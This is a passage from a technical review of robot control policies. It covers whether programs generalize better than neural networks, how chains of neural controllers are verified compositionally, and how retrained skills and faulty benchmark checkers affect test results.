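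Of the 13 cautious networks that learned the easier training track, 76% could finish laps on one new track and 69% on the other. All four that learned the harder track finished laps on both of its new tracks, and on one of these their laps averaged 33 seconds faster than the program's. However, 17 of 30 networks never learned the easier track, and 11 of 15 never learned the harder one. An engineer would notice such failures before deployment, but would have to do many training runs.

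A second experiment involved Karel, a simulated robot that moves through a grid. Earlier networks saw the entire grid, while the programs could check only the cells near the robot. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network the same limited view plus its own last action. After training on grids up to 12 cells wide, it scored perfectly on four of five tasks in grids 100 cells wide, compared with two for the programs from the earlier study.

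The third task, leaving a tight parking space, was difficult for both programs and networks. Two of 30 programs and none of 15 networks solved all 100 test cases. If two successes fell at random among the 45 policies, both would be programs 44% of the time, so this result is hardly evidence that programs are better. On average, the programs solved 16% of the tests and the networks 18%. But the networks' success rate had fallen much further from training, where it was 86%, than the programs' had.

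Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to generalize better on tasks that need data structures such as queues. In a maze with wide open spaces, a language model wrote a program that searches the cells in order of distance from the start. The program succeeded on maps of every tested size, while networks scored about 0.1 out of 1. But the networks also failed on the training maps, so their scores reflect what they could learn rather than how well they generalized. The program also assumes that the robot can jump between distant cells, which no physical robot can do.

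*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a later version of the study that appeared at a machine learning conference in 2026, attributes much of the reported gap to uncontrolled differences between experiments. It appears to have had no independent reply so far. Until someone shows otherwise, it is safer not to count better generalization as a benefit of programs as such. COAP's lower success rate on randomized layouts is another reason for caution.

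The arguments from proof and repair don't depend on this dispute. Rajabpour and colleagues treat ease of verification as a separate advantage. For robots, the evidence for repair is stronger than the evidence for proof because it includes trials on physical machines, while the proofs cover simulated systems whose equations the researchers knew in advance.

### From small controllers to vision-language-action models

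The largest networks in the 2019 experiments had two hidden layers of 1,200 and 900 neurons, or about 1.1 million weights. π0.5 has about 2,500 times as many. Extraction research hasn't come much closer to networks of that size. *DiPRL* (2026) still compares programs, VIPER trees and networks on tasks such as balancing a pole and steering a simulated four-legged robot, and it limits the trees and programs to six levels of decisions.

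No one appears to have published an attempt to replace a VLA with an extracted program or tree. Some related work has other aims. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) extracts a decision tree to help explain a policy's behavior, but the original policy stays in control. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) examines the internals of VLAs and describes as small-scale an earlier effort to link a learned policy to logic rules.

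Camera images are a large part of the difficulty. A VIPER tree compares one input at a time with a threshold, which makes sense for the speed of a ball but not for the brightness of one pixel. If a mug moves slightly, it covers different pixels, so the tree would need new branches for each position. Bastani and colleagues avoided this by giving the tree seven numbers about the ball and paddle, even though its teacher worked from images. Verma and colleagues left camera input to future work.

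The reasons for using a neural teacher have also weakened, because language models can now write control programs. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model writes the program's structure and numerical optimization sets its constants. Its Pong program scored +18, where 21 is perfect. *EliteTable* (2026) improves control programs by repeatedly editing their source code, but includes no matched comparison with neural training. Large learned policies may not be the best teachers either. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reports that the best learned policy succeeds in 51.0% of episodes on RoboLab-120, a manipulation benchmark, while a general AI model that controls the robot step by step succeeds in 85.6%. A program that only imitated the learned policy would probably do no better.

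One way around the image problem is to replace only the part of the policy that makes decisions. In *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), a vision-language model turns each image into named features, and reinforcement learning trains a decision tree that chooses actions from them. An engineer could verify the tree or adjust its thresholds, as in the soccer example. The proof would hold only when the features are correct, and a neural network would still supply them.

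## Proofs for chains of separately verified neural controllers

If a task is too long to verify with one neural network, engineers may be able to verify it by splitting it among several small ones. They verify each controller over a short part of the task, then have to prove that the parts fit together. The standard tool for this is the assume-guarantee rule, which requires a proof for each hand-off between controllers.

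### The assume-guarantee rule

Let {P} C {Q} mean that controller C, started when its precondition P holds, finishes safely and meets its postcondition Q. The notation comes from Hoare logic, a method for proving programs correct that dates from 1969. For two controllers in sequence, the rule is

{P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and Q₁ ⇒ P₂ and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂} together give {P₁} C₁; C₂ {Q₂}

If each part meets its postcondition whenever its precondition holds, and the first part's postcondition implies the second part's precondition, then the two-part chain is correct. The chain has its own contract, so it can serve as the first part of a longer chain.

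The middle condition covers the hand-off. Suppose an engineer has proved that `grasp` leaves the mug tilted by at most 10 degrees, and that `lift` works for tilts of up to 5 degrees. These proofs don't show that the chain works, because a tilt of 8 degrees satisfies Q₁ but violates P₂. The engineer can improve `grasp` until the tilt never exceeds 5 degrees, or prove that `lift` works up to 10. Either change leaves the other function's proof valid. A composition test would miss the problem if `grasp` rarely produced such a tilt.

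### Reusing proofs of hand-written skills

Knüppel, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Skill-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied this kind of reasoning to hand-written control code for an unmanned vehicle that follows another along the hard shoulder of a road. They arranged the vehicle's skills in a graph, where complex skills such as keeping a distance depend on simpler ones such as braking. For each skill, they had to prove

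assume → [α] safe

where "assume" combines the guarantees of the skills directly below, α is the skill's program together with the vehicle's equations of motion, and the brackets mean "after every run of". The speed controller, for example, may assume that the brakes can slow the vehicle by at least 5 meters per second squared. It has to keep the speed at or below 2.7 meters per second.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X found proofs for three of the four main skills automatically and needed a person's guidance for the fourth. One graph covers keeping a distance and another staying in the lane, and both use the speed controller. Proving the two graphs and then their combination from scratch takes 69,093 proof steps. Reuse cuts the total to 32,662, because a theorem allows engineers to merge two proved graphs if the merged assumptions don't contradict each other. This saves steps only for engineers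 who want all three proofs, since proving the combination alone takes 32,662 steps with or without reuse.

A second theorem, about turning a graph back into a single program, is wrong as printed. The assembled program runs only one of a skill's sub-skills, chosen arbitrarily, before the skill itself. Suppose one sub-skill sets x to 1, another sets y to 1, and the main skill has both results as its precondition, computes z = x + y, and guarantees z = 2. Each proof is correct, but if x and y start at 0, the assembled program sets only one of them and ends with z = 1. Both sub-skills have to run before the main skill.

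The graph also contains perception skills, with requirements such as measuring the angle to the lane marking to within half a degree. The proofs of the control skills can assume that these requirements are met, but they don't show that a camera meets them.

### A racing car with a controller for each kind of corridor

With neural controllers, the same rule can cover an unlimited number of race tracks. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on a simulated small racing car that steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with lasers. The tracks are made of five kinds of corridor, each 1.5 meters wide: straight, 90-degree left and right turns, and 120-degree left and right turns.

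Two trained networks cover all five kinds of corridor. One handles 90-degree right turns and straight corridors, and the other handles 120-degree right turns. For left turns, the software mirrors the lidar readings and reverses the steering. A predictor made of six more small networks uses the lidar readings to estimate which kind of corridor the car is in and selects the controller.

Every corridor has the same precondition, a box of permitted states:

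| Quantity | Permitted range at the start of a corridor |
|---|---|
| Distance from the left wall | 75 to 83 cm |
| Distance past the entrance | 0 to 24 cm |
| Heading | 0.24 degrees right to 0.11 degrees left of straight ahead |
| Speed | exactly 2.4 m/s |

Software generated these ranges by simulating the controllers from many starting states, and Ivanov and colleagues enlarged them slightly for the proofs. The postcondition is the corresponding box at the end of the corridor, where the next corridor begins.

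The proof has two parts. For each kind of corridor, the car must get from every state in the first box to the second without touching a wall. For each pair of corridors, the second box of one must lie inside the first box of the other. Together, these show that the car completes any sequence of these corridors without a crash. Five corridor proofs cover all 9,765,625 sequences of ten corridors. Straight corridors can have any length above a minimum, so their proof uses induction to show that the car keeps returning to a small set of positions and headings as it moves forward.

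The predictor makes mistakes. For instance, a corridor with a sharp turn looks straight if the corner is beyond the lidar's 5-meter range. Ivanov and colleagues therefore verified the complete controller in each corridor, including whichever network the predictor selects, even if it selects the wrong one. The proofs are separate for each corridor but not for each network, so if an engineer retrains the network for sharp turns, every corridor in which the predictor might select it needs a new proof.

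The verifier split the starting box for each turn into 1,000 pieces and bounded the car's path from each, which took between 5.8 and 12.2 hours per piece on average, depending on the turn. All four turns took about 36,500 hours of computing, or 19 days on the 80-core machine if every core stayed busy. Only about 5% of that time went into the networks, and the rest went into the car's motion and the many ways the rays can hit different walls.

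The hand-off accounts for more than 99% of the computing time for turns, because the moment of switching is uncertain by a tenth of a second. The controller runs ten times per second, so the car can travel up to 24 centimeters into a new corridor before the software can react. Without this delay, 20 pieces per turn were enough, and the four turns took about 208 hours in total.

The lidar in the proof is idealized. A real scan has 1,081 rays, but the model uses 21 because the work grows exponentially with their number. Simple geometry determines the length of each ray. A ray at angle α that hits the right wall of a straight corridor has the length

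d / cos(θ − α)

where d is the distance to the wall and θ is the car's heading. The formula includes no measurement noise, and the model has no rays that fail to return. A real car would also find it hard to stay within a heading range of about a third of a degree or at exactly 2.4 meters per second, and the proof doesn't cover a car outside the box.

Splitting the task also helped with training. Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks of three sizes on one complete track, and none finished a lap safely. But they had to retrain the separate controllers three or four times, with different rewards, before the proofs succeeded.

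Engineers can also verify the second controller without specifying a fixed box of starting states in advance. In *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022) computed a set containing every state the system might be in when the first controller finishes, and began the analysis of the second controller from that set. The result applies only to that sequence, so changing the first controller means analyzing every later one again. Their method handles drones and other systems whose equations of motion are linear.

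### Required success rates

Many learned skills occasionally fail, so nobody can prove that they always meet their postconditions. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) instead requires a minimum success rate. Each learned subsystem has a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit, and must reach an exit state in time with probability at least p. A high-level model treats each subsystem as a single step that either succeeds or ends the task. Software uses this model to choose a route and calculate the success rate each subsystem needs.

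If three subsystems run in sequence and the whole task has to succeed 95% of the time, equal rates must satisfy

p³ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.983

Five subsystems need about 0.990 each. A stronger subsystem can make up for a weaker one. If two subsystems in a chain of three reach 0.99, the third needs only 0.969.

Neary and colleagues tested the method in a simulated labyrinth where every move has a 10% chance of going wrong and touching lava ends the task. The shortest route used four subsystems, and the one for the upper lava room needed a success rate of 97%. It reached only 88% after its full training budget of 500,000 steps, so the route could not have met the 95% target even if the other three subsystems had been perfect. The software switched to a detour with five subsystems, required 99% from each, and trained them until the complete system met the target. This took less than 2 million training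 steps, compared with about 30 million for a single network, although the single network didn't have the advantage of predefined entry and exit points.

The guarantee rests on a theorem with a strict condition. If σ(s) is a subsystem's success rate from entry state s, then

σ(s) ≥ p for every entry state s

must hold for each subsystem. The whole task then succeeds at least as often as the high-level model predicts. An average over typical starting states doesn't satisfy this condition, however many trials it includes.

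Suppose `place` is the last of three learned skills. It always succeeds when the mug is upright and succeeds half the time when the mug is tilted. Engineers test it from typical starts, 97% of them upright, and measure

0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 98.5%

The measured success rate of `place` is above the required 98.3%. But the skill before it leaves the mug tilted in 40% of runs, and `place` succeeds only 50% of the time from a tilted start, so its success rate in the chain is only 80%. If the other two skills each succeed 98.5% of the time, the whole task succeeds in about 78% of runs, while multiplying the three measured rates predicts 96%. The theorem doesn't apply here because a tilted mug is a permitted entry state, and `place` doesn't reach the required rate from it.

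Neary and colleagues estimated each rate from 300 runs that began at the subsystem's entry state. In a labyrinth, an entry state is a grid position and a direction, so testing every one is realistic, but a gripper can hold a mug in infinitely many ways. Sampling error matters even with a single entry state. If all 300 runs succeed, the true rate is at least 99.0% with 95% confidence. One failure lowers this bound to 98.4%, which is too low for the five-part route. Neary and colleagues also ran the complete system, and its success rate closely matched the prediction.

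Both cases require the exit states of one part to lie inside the entry states of the next. The racing car has a proof that covers every state in the entry box, while the evidence for the labyrinth is a sample of runs. Engineers could instead measure each skill's success rate from the states in which the previous skill ends. Multiplying those rates gives a sound estimate for that chain, but the estimate may no longer hold once someone replaces an earlier skill.

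### A contract for the camera

Ivanov and colleagues could include the lidar in their proof because a formula gives the length of each ray. Camera images have no such formula. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, therefore left the camera and its network out of the analysis and calculated what the rest of the system needs from them. They used a form of the assume-guarantee rule for parts that run side by side:

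⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨S⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩ together give ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨S⟩

M₁ is the controller together with the vehicle's motion, M₂ is the camera with its network, and S is the safety rule. The first condition is that M₁ is safe as long as the assumption A holds. The second is that M₂ always satisfies A.

Păsăreanu and colleagues studied a system that steers an airplane along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates from each image how far the plane is from the center line and which way it points. The plane must stay within 8 meters of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The researchers divided the positions into left, center and right, and the headings into left, straight and right. Their software first allowed every sequence of estimates, then removed those that could lead to a violation. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, which permits every network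 that would keep the plane safe.

This assumption allows some errors in the estimate. Suppose the plane is on the right and points to the right. Three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable: the correct one and two wrong ones, "center, pointing right" and "right, pointing straight". All three make the controller steer left. With any other estimate, the controller goes straight or steers right, and the plane breaks a limit.

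Păsăreanu and colleagues also published error rates for the network, based on 11,108 images. If errors in position and heading are independent, as their model assumes, the network gives the exact answer in this state only 31% of the time and one that satisfies the contract 74% of the time.

The second condition of the rule therefore has no proof, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider one infeasible. They instead use the assumption as a run-time monitor that aborts the operation when the sequence of estimates isn't one the assumption permits. The plane's true position isn't available while it taxis, so they derived a stricter version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. They confirmed with a model checker that the plane never breaks a limit with this monitor. But the probability of an abort approaches 100% as the trip gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.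 The method guarantees safety in the model if aborting is safe, but it doesn't guarantee that the plane arrives.

The calculation takes little time. With 101 positions instead of three, the model of the controller and plane has 92,709 states, which the software reduced to an assumption with 301 states in 82 seconds.

### When the light changes

A network's error rate depends on conditions such as light. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. In 2025, Watson, Alur and colleagues, in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, built a separate probability model for each condition. They call a fixed number of steps under one condition a scenario, and they join scenarios with a version of the rule that allows for errors. The claim {P} C {Q} {ε} means that if P holds at the start, scenario C fails with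 probability at most ε, and Q holds afterwards if it doesn't fail. Two scenarios in sequence then fail with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)

provided that the first Q implies the second P. Here P and Q limit how likely each state is. This addresses the problem with `place`, because the hand-off condition can include a limit on how often the mug arrives tilted.

In an example with two states, a scenario fails 20% of the time from the first state and 10% of the time from the second. P requires that neither state has a probability above 70%. The worst permitted start gives

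0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 17%

Watson and colleagues give 15% as the bound in this example, but the failure probability from this start is higher. If the scenario doesn't fail, the probability of the first state is then between 37% and 58%, so P holds again and the bound that follows from P applies to the next scenario too. A chain of three scenarios therefore fails at most 43% of the time.

For a fixed sequence, the software can calculate the worst failure probability exactly within the model. These are the results for the taxiing plane over two scenarios of 20 steps each, when it starts centered and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

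| Light | Worst failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% |

The single model would not show that the system works fairly well in bright light and poorly in the dark. Watson and colleagues also studied a simplified racing car that moves on a grid. It failed at most 6.9% of the time over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns, from similarly favorable starts. Unlike Ivanov and colleagues, they assumed that the car always has correct information about which kind of corridor it is in.

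If the order of the scenarios is unknown in advance, the bounds on the probability of failure are too loose to be of much use. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the software found a bound of 30.6% per scenario, which grows to 52% after two scenarios and 97% after ten. For tracks that include left turns, the bound is 74% for a single corridor. The earlier proof for the racing car ruled out failures for any order of corridors, but only with exact lidar readings and a tiny box of starting states.

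The calculation also assumes that the estimate at each step depends only on the light and the plane's approximate position and heading, not on earlier errors. Real errors tend to come in clusters, as with the patrol robot's missed detections, so the plane could keep steering the wrong way and the true risk could be higher than calculated.

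## Swapping one learned skill in a chain

Few learned skills have proofs that cover their hand-offs, so engineers usually rely on test results, and retraining a skill may invalidate some of them. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how much one retrained skill changes the success of a four-skill chain. They also studied whether testing the new skill alone, which takes fewer resources, could replace retesting the whole chain.

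### Sixteen networks and two kinds of test

In the main task, two simulated robot arms must put a peg into a hole. Qin and colleagues divided the task into four phases (reach, grasp, lift and place) and trained a separate neural network to control each one. They trained every network four times with the same settings but a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the practice scenes. This imitates routine retraining. The four versions are labeled A to D below, and each original chain uses the same version for all four phases.

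The chain test runs four networks in order in each of 100 episodes. The solo test lets one network control the robot for a whole episode and counts how often it completes the task. For the reach network, this tests whether it can insert the peg without the other three, whereas an ordinary unit test would check whether the arms got to the right position.

To measure the effect of a swap, Qin and colleagues replaced only one of the four networks. They ran the old and new chains from the same 100 starting scenes so that neither had easier scenes.

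These are the success rates of the networks alone, in percent:

| Phase | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 5 | 3 | 27 | 88 |
| Grasp | 2 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Lift | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Place | 32 | 27 | 2 | 22 |

Reach network D completed the task in 88.0% of episodes, and no other network exceeded 32.0%. The next table shows the success of complete chains with each reach network, with the original chains on the diagonal.

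| Other three networks | Reach A | Reach B | Reach C | Reach D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 13 | 28 | 68 |
| B | 29 | 19 | 48 | 74 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 31 | 77 |
| D | 17 | 12 | 40 | 71 |

Chain A's success rate rose from 16% to 68% when it received reach network D. Chain D's fell by 31 to 59 percentage points when it received any other reach network. These gains and losses nearly cancel, so the average effect of a swap is close to zero. Qin and colleagues also tested all 16 mixtures of versions A and D. The eight with reach network D averaged 70.5% success, compared with 18.1% for the other eight.

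The network inserts the peg on its own in 88% of episodes, so it does much more than reach. Chains that included it succeeded less often (68% to 77%), which suggests that handing control to the other networks lowered the success rate. The experiment's results may therefore reflect having one network that can do the whole task more than having a better first step.

In the other phases, a network's solo score poorly predicted how well a chain would perform with it. Grasp network C never completed the task alone, but chain D succeeded in 83% of episodes with network C, compared with 65% with its own grasp network.

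### Blended weights and unusual behavior

The four versions differ in many ways, so reach network D could have helped for some reason unrelated to its solo score. Qin and colleagues tested this by blending weights:

θ_α = (1 − α)θ_s + αθ_D

Here θ_D is the weights of reach network D, θ_s is the weights of another reach network, and α goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Three starting networks and 11 values of α give 33 points. Networks near the middle of the range mostly failed, as averages of two separately trained networks often do. The chains that used them also failed, and chain success recovered at the same values of α as solo success. The correlation between the two was 0.94. Part of this correlation comes from blends that failed both tests, but it supports using the solo score to predict chain success for this phase of this task.

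It would take less work to predict the best network from how the networks behave, without judging whether they succeed. Qin and colleagues measured how much each network's motor commands differed from those of the other versions, but this didn't single out the best one, reach network D, which ranked third of four. The most unusual was network B, which had a solo score of 3%. Motion smoothness, path length and the spread of end states didn't identify network D either. Its end states were about 30% less spread out than the average for the others.

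### Where solo scores stop predicting

A second task, opening a door, shows that a skill's position in the chain matters. Chain B never opened the door in 30 episodes. Swapping in grasp network A, which scored 73.3% alone, raised the chain's success rate to 83.3%. With place network C, which scored 80.0% alone, the chain still failed every time. Qin and colleagues explain that a good last phase can't rescue an attempt that has already gone wrong. The place network also had the whole episode to open the door when tested alone, but only the end of the episode in the chain.

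Two of the other door chains already succeeded in every episode, and their success rate stayed at 90% or higher with every new grasp network. A new skill's high score when tested alone therefore predicts a large gain only if the old skill was limiting the chain's success.

On the remaining five tasks, solo success didn't distinguish the versions. All 16 networks scored 100% in a simple picking task and zero in the other four tasks. For one of those four, a stacking task, Qin and colleagues tried longer training, which produced no successes, and a changed reward, which never produced more than one success in 30 episodes. Many useful skills would score zero on this test because they do only part of a task. Even a reliable `grasp` function can't put a mug on a shelf by itself if it only closes the gripper.

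All seven tasks are simulated and use the same type of arm. The versions were completely retrained with new seeds. Fine-tuning an existing network might change its behavior less, so the effects could be smaller.

### Deciding which updates to retest

For the peg task, there are 12 ways to replace one version with another in each of four phases, which gives 48 possible updates. The reference label calls an update good if it raised the chain's measured success rate, and a regression if the rate fell or stayed the same. Qin and colleagues compared several rules with this label:

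- The solo rule accepts a new network if it scores at most 5 points lower alone than the old one.
- Full retesting runs every new chain and accepts a drop of up to 5 points.
- The combined rule trusts the solo scores if they differ by at least 10 points, and retests the chain otherwise.

| Rule | Agreement with the label | Chains retested |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 50.0% | 0 of 48 |
| Solo rule | 75.0% | 0 of 48 |
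| Full retesting | 75.0% | 48 of 48 |
| Combined rule | 81.25% | 24 of 48 |

When Qin and colleagues ran the same number of retests (24) on randomly chosen updates, agreement averaged 75.1% and reached 81.25% in only 3.9% of simulations. Choosing updates by the gap between solo scores therefore worked better than choosing at random.

The combined rule cuts the runs of new chains from 4,800 to 2,400, but testing each of the 16 networks on its own adds 1,600, so the net saving is 800 runs. The saving grows if many chains use the same networks, because each network needs its solo test only once.

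The solo rule made some serious mistakes. In chain B, it accepted all three replacements for the lift network, although each cut the chain's success rate from 37% to between 8% and 22%. None of the lift networks scored above 6% alone, so their solo scores did not reveal the problem. The combined rule retested the chain with each replacement and rejected all three.

### Why full retesting agreed only 75% of the time

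Full retesting disagreed with the label on 12 of the 48 updates because it allows small drops in measured success. It accepted all 12, while the label counts them as regressions. Success fell by at most 5 points in 11 of them and stayed the same in the other. Both methods use the same runs, so without this tolerance they could differ only on exact ties.

The results also depend on the number of episodes. With only 30 per chain, success rates can change only in steps of 3.3 points, so fewer updates fall within the tolerated range. At that number, agreement was 85.4% for full retesting and 75.0% for the combined rule.

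The combined rule's nine disagreements are all among the same 12 updates, so it accepted no update that lowered measured success by more than 5 points. Its lead over full retesting comes from rejecting three updates that lowered success slightly, and Qin and colleagues found that chance could easily explain a lead of this size (p = 0.25).

Their published scores suggest the lead means even less. Each original chain was the baseline for swaps in four phases, so it has four scores from what should be the same 100 starting scenes. Chain B scored 19%, 36%, 37% and 28%. Evidently, repeated runs from the same scenes can differ by much more than the 5-point tolerance.

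Averaging the four scores gives each chain a more reliable baseline and changes five of the 48 labels, including all three that gave the combined rule its lead. If the rules' decisions stay the same, full retesting agrees with 39 labels and the combined rule with 36, the reverse of the published result. The data support the claim that the combined rule does about as well with half the chain retests, but not the claim that it is more accurate.

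Detecting a small regression takes far more runs than this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 25%, an engineer would need about 1,250 independent runs of each chain.

### Testing the parts and testing the whole

Software researchers described this problem long before robots had learned skills. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, proposed eight axioms for any rule that decides whether a program has had enough testing. One of them states that tests can be adequate for each of two programs without being adequate for the two in sequence. This happens with two short hand-written functions:

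```python
def grasp(obj):
    grip = "rim" if obj.width > 0.10 else "side"
    close_gripper(obj, grip)

def lift(obj):
    speed = 0.2 if obj.mass > 0.5 else 0.6
    move_up(speed)
```

Suppose an engineer tests the two functions with a narrow, light mug and a wide, heavy pot. The robot holds the mug by the side and lifts it fast, and it holds the pot by the rim and lifts it slowly. Both tests pass, and together they run every branch of both functions. Then someone hands the robot a wide, 200-gram plastic bowl. The robot holds it by the rim, lifts it fast and drops it. The two tests covered only two of the four paths through the sequence.

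These tests would score perfectly on branch coverage, a common measure of testing. Weyuker points out that branch coverage doesn't satisfy this axiom, because tests that run every branch of both parts also run every branch of the sequence. Path coverage does satisfy it, but the number of paths doubles with every independent yes-or-no choice, so ten choices give 1,024 paths.

Conversely, another axiom states that tests adequate for a whole program may not be adequate for its parts. Weyuker's example is a sorting routine inside a program that always gives it data already in order. The program may pass every test even if the routine can't sort. Similarly, if `grasp` always delivers the mug upright, a thousand successful runs of the chain don't test how `lift` handles a tilted mug, which a new version of `grasp` may deliver.

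Both axioms state only that such programs exist. If `lift` always moved slowly, the two tests would cover both paths through the sequence.

### What source code still offers

Hand-written functions can therefore pass separately and still fail together, just as learned skills can. But engineers can use the source code to find which old tests a change might affect. Ekstazi, a tool for ordinary software, records which files each test uses and reruns a test only if one of those files has changed.

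Qin and colleagues applied this method to their 48 updates. When they tracked source files, it selected no tests, because every version of a network came from the same training code. When they tracked the files that hold the weights, it selected all 48. Tracking weight files could still avoid the need to retest chains that don't use the new network, but it can't distinguish a harmless update from a harmful one.

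If a programmer changes only the rim grip in a hand-written `grasp` function, tests that never reach that branch should give the same results as before, as long as the tests are repeatable and nothing else has changed. The same can't be assumed for a retrained network, because retraining may change its behavior on any input.

However, this analysis follows files and function calls, and skills also affect each other through the objects they move. After a change to `grasp`, the tool would rerun composition tests that use both `grasp` and `place` but skip the unit tests of `place`. Skipping them is reasonable, since `place` still does the same thing from the same starting state. But the new `grasp` may deliver the mug at an angle that none of those unit tests includes, and the analysis can't add a test for that angle because it only selects from existing ones.

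### Predicting a chain from tests of its parts

One way to deal with changed inputs is to record how often a function fails for each kind of input. Hamlet, Mason and Woit, in *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, propose a data sheet for software components, like those that manufacturers publish for electrical parts. The developer divides the possible inputs into classes and measures the failure rate fᵢ in each. If a share hᵢ of the inputs in a particular system belongs to class i, the component's reliability there is

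R = Σ hᵢ(1 − fᵢ)

In their example, component A computes √|x − 13| and passes the result to component B. A fails on 1% of negative inputs, 0.1% of positive ones and never on zero. With 30% negative inputs, 10% zeros and 60% positive ones, its reliability is 99.6%. The designer then runs A on sample inputs to find out what B will receive. About 76% of A's results are above 100, where B fails 2% of the time, and nearly all the rest are between 1 and 100, where B never fails. B's reliability is therefore 98.5%, and that of the pair is

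0.996 × 0.985 ≈ 98.1%

(The published total is 88.3%, because the calculation uses a failure rate of 1 for zeros instead of 0.)

If B's developer had tested it with numbers drawn evenly from its whole range, about half would have been negative. B fails on 10% of negative numbers, so its measured reliability would have been only 94% instead of 98.5%. That test is too pessimistic for this chain, because A never outputs a negative number. Testing a skill alone can also be too optimistic, as with the `place` skill in the previous section, which worked only half the time on tilted mugs. A data sheet with separate success rates for upright and tilted mugs would have predicted its lower success in the chain.

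Hamlet and colleagues leave experiments to validate the theory for future work. They also acknowledge that if A gives wrong results, the calculation of what B receives may be wrong too. Choosing the classes is even harder for learned skills. An engineer may group mugs by tilt, but a network might fail because of a reflection on the handle.

*Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023) avoids this choice by saving the states that actually occur at each hand-off. It simulates a car that has to stay 5 to 15 meters behind another. The two cars drive to an intersection, where the lead car turns left, turns right or goes straight with equal probability. The software simulates the approach until the distribution of end positions settles, then starts each of the three continuations from those positions.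 The probability of keeping the right distance throughout is the approach's success rate times the average success rate of the three continuations.

This took about a quarter of the simulator steps needed for complete drives (3.85 or 4.18 times fewer, depending on the sampling method) and gave similar estimates. It also showed that all the violations happened after the approach. The method works for rules that software can check separately at each moment, such as a distance limit. A limit on total retries would need a counter in the saved state. For a robot hand, the saved state must include exactly how the mug sits between the fingers, which a simulator can store but a physical robot can only estimate.

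The end states of one skill can also serve as starting points for training the next. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to reach for a cube, then to grasp it and then to lift it. After training each skill, they ran it 500 times and saved the complete simulator state whenever it succeeded. They then trained the next skill starting from these saved states. This prepares `lift` for the states that `grasp` produces, but a retrained `grasp` may end in states that `lift` was never trained from.

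Matching the starting states doesn't guarantee a reliable chain. In a navigation task, Nouri and colleagues trained one skill for moving within a room and another for crossing a doorway. They set training to stop when a skill succeeded in 95% of its recent practice episodes. A trip to the farthest of the four rooms should need five skill calls, so if each call succeeded 95% of the time, the trip would succeed about 77% of the time. But in new layouts, the average success rate over all trips was 55.5%. One possible reason is that they trained the within-room skill in only one room.

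### How many runs a claim needs

Four phases with four versions each make 4⁴ = 256 chains. Testing each chain 100 times takes 25,600 runs, or almost 18 days without a break on a physical robot at one minute per run. A fifth version of one skill adds 64 chains and 6,400 runs. Ten phases with four versions each would make more than a million chains.

Even 100 successes in a row show only, at 95% confidence, that a chain's failure rate is below about 3%. If the chain fails with probability p, the chance of 100 successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is 2.95%. At the same confidence, showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

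Failure-rate bounds from separate tests of the skills can be added to bound the chain's failure rate, because the chain can fail only if one of its skills fails. Suppose each of four skills passes all 100 of its test runs. Each then has a failure rate below 3% with 95% confidence, and the four bounds add up to 12% for the chain. But each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that all four hold could be as low as about 80%. For 95% confidence overall, each bound has to rise to 4.3%, and the sum to about 17%.

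A joint calculation gives a better result from the same 400 runs. If the skills' failure rates are p₁ to p₄, the chance that all the runs succeed is

[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]¹⁰⁰

The expression in brackets is the chain's success rate. The bound on the chain's failure rate is therefore 3%, the same as after 100 successful runs of the complete chain.

Both calculations assume that each skill's tests start from the states where the previous skill successfully ends, and that these states occur as often in the tests as in the chain. The runs must also be independent, because a hundred lifts from one saved grasp, for example, would mostly test that grasp.

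Replacing a skill invalidates the test results for that skill and every skill after it. In the peg task, the swaps that mattered most were in the first phase, so they would invalidate the test results for all the later skills.

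## When the test's verdict is wrong

A software test usually comes with its expected answer, but a robot test needs a success checker to determine whether, for example, a mug is on the shelf, and the checker can be wrong. Simulated benchmarks mostly use hand-written checkers that read object positions from the simulator. These checkers' verdicts are the main evidence of how well code policies and VLAs perform.

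### Faults in the benchmarks

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (*Faster and Better?*, 2026) became suspicious when faster versions of a vision-language-action model (VLA) sometimes scored higher than the original, because the faster versions only approximate the original network's computation and should rarely do better. They audited seven simulated benchmarks and found 22 bugs and four design limitations, such as checkers that are too lenient.

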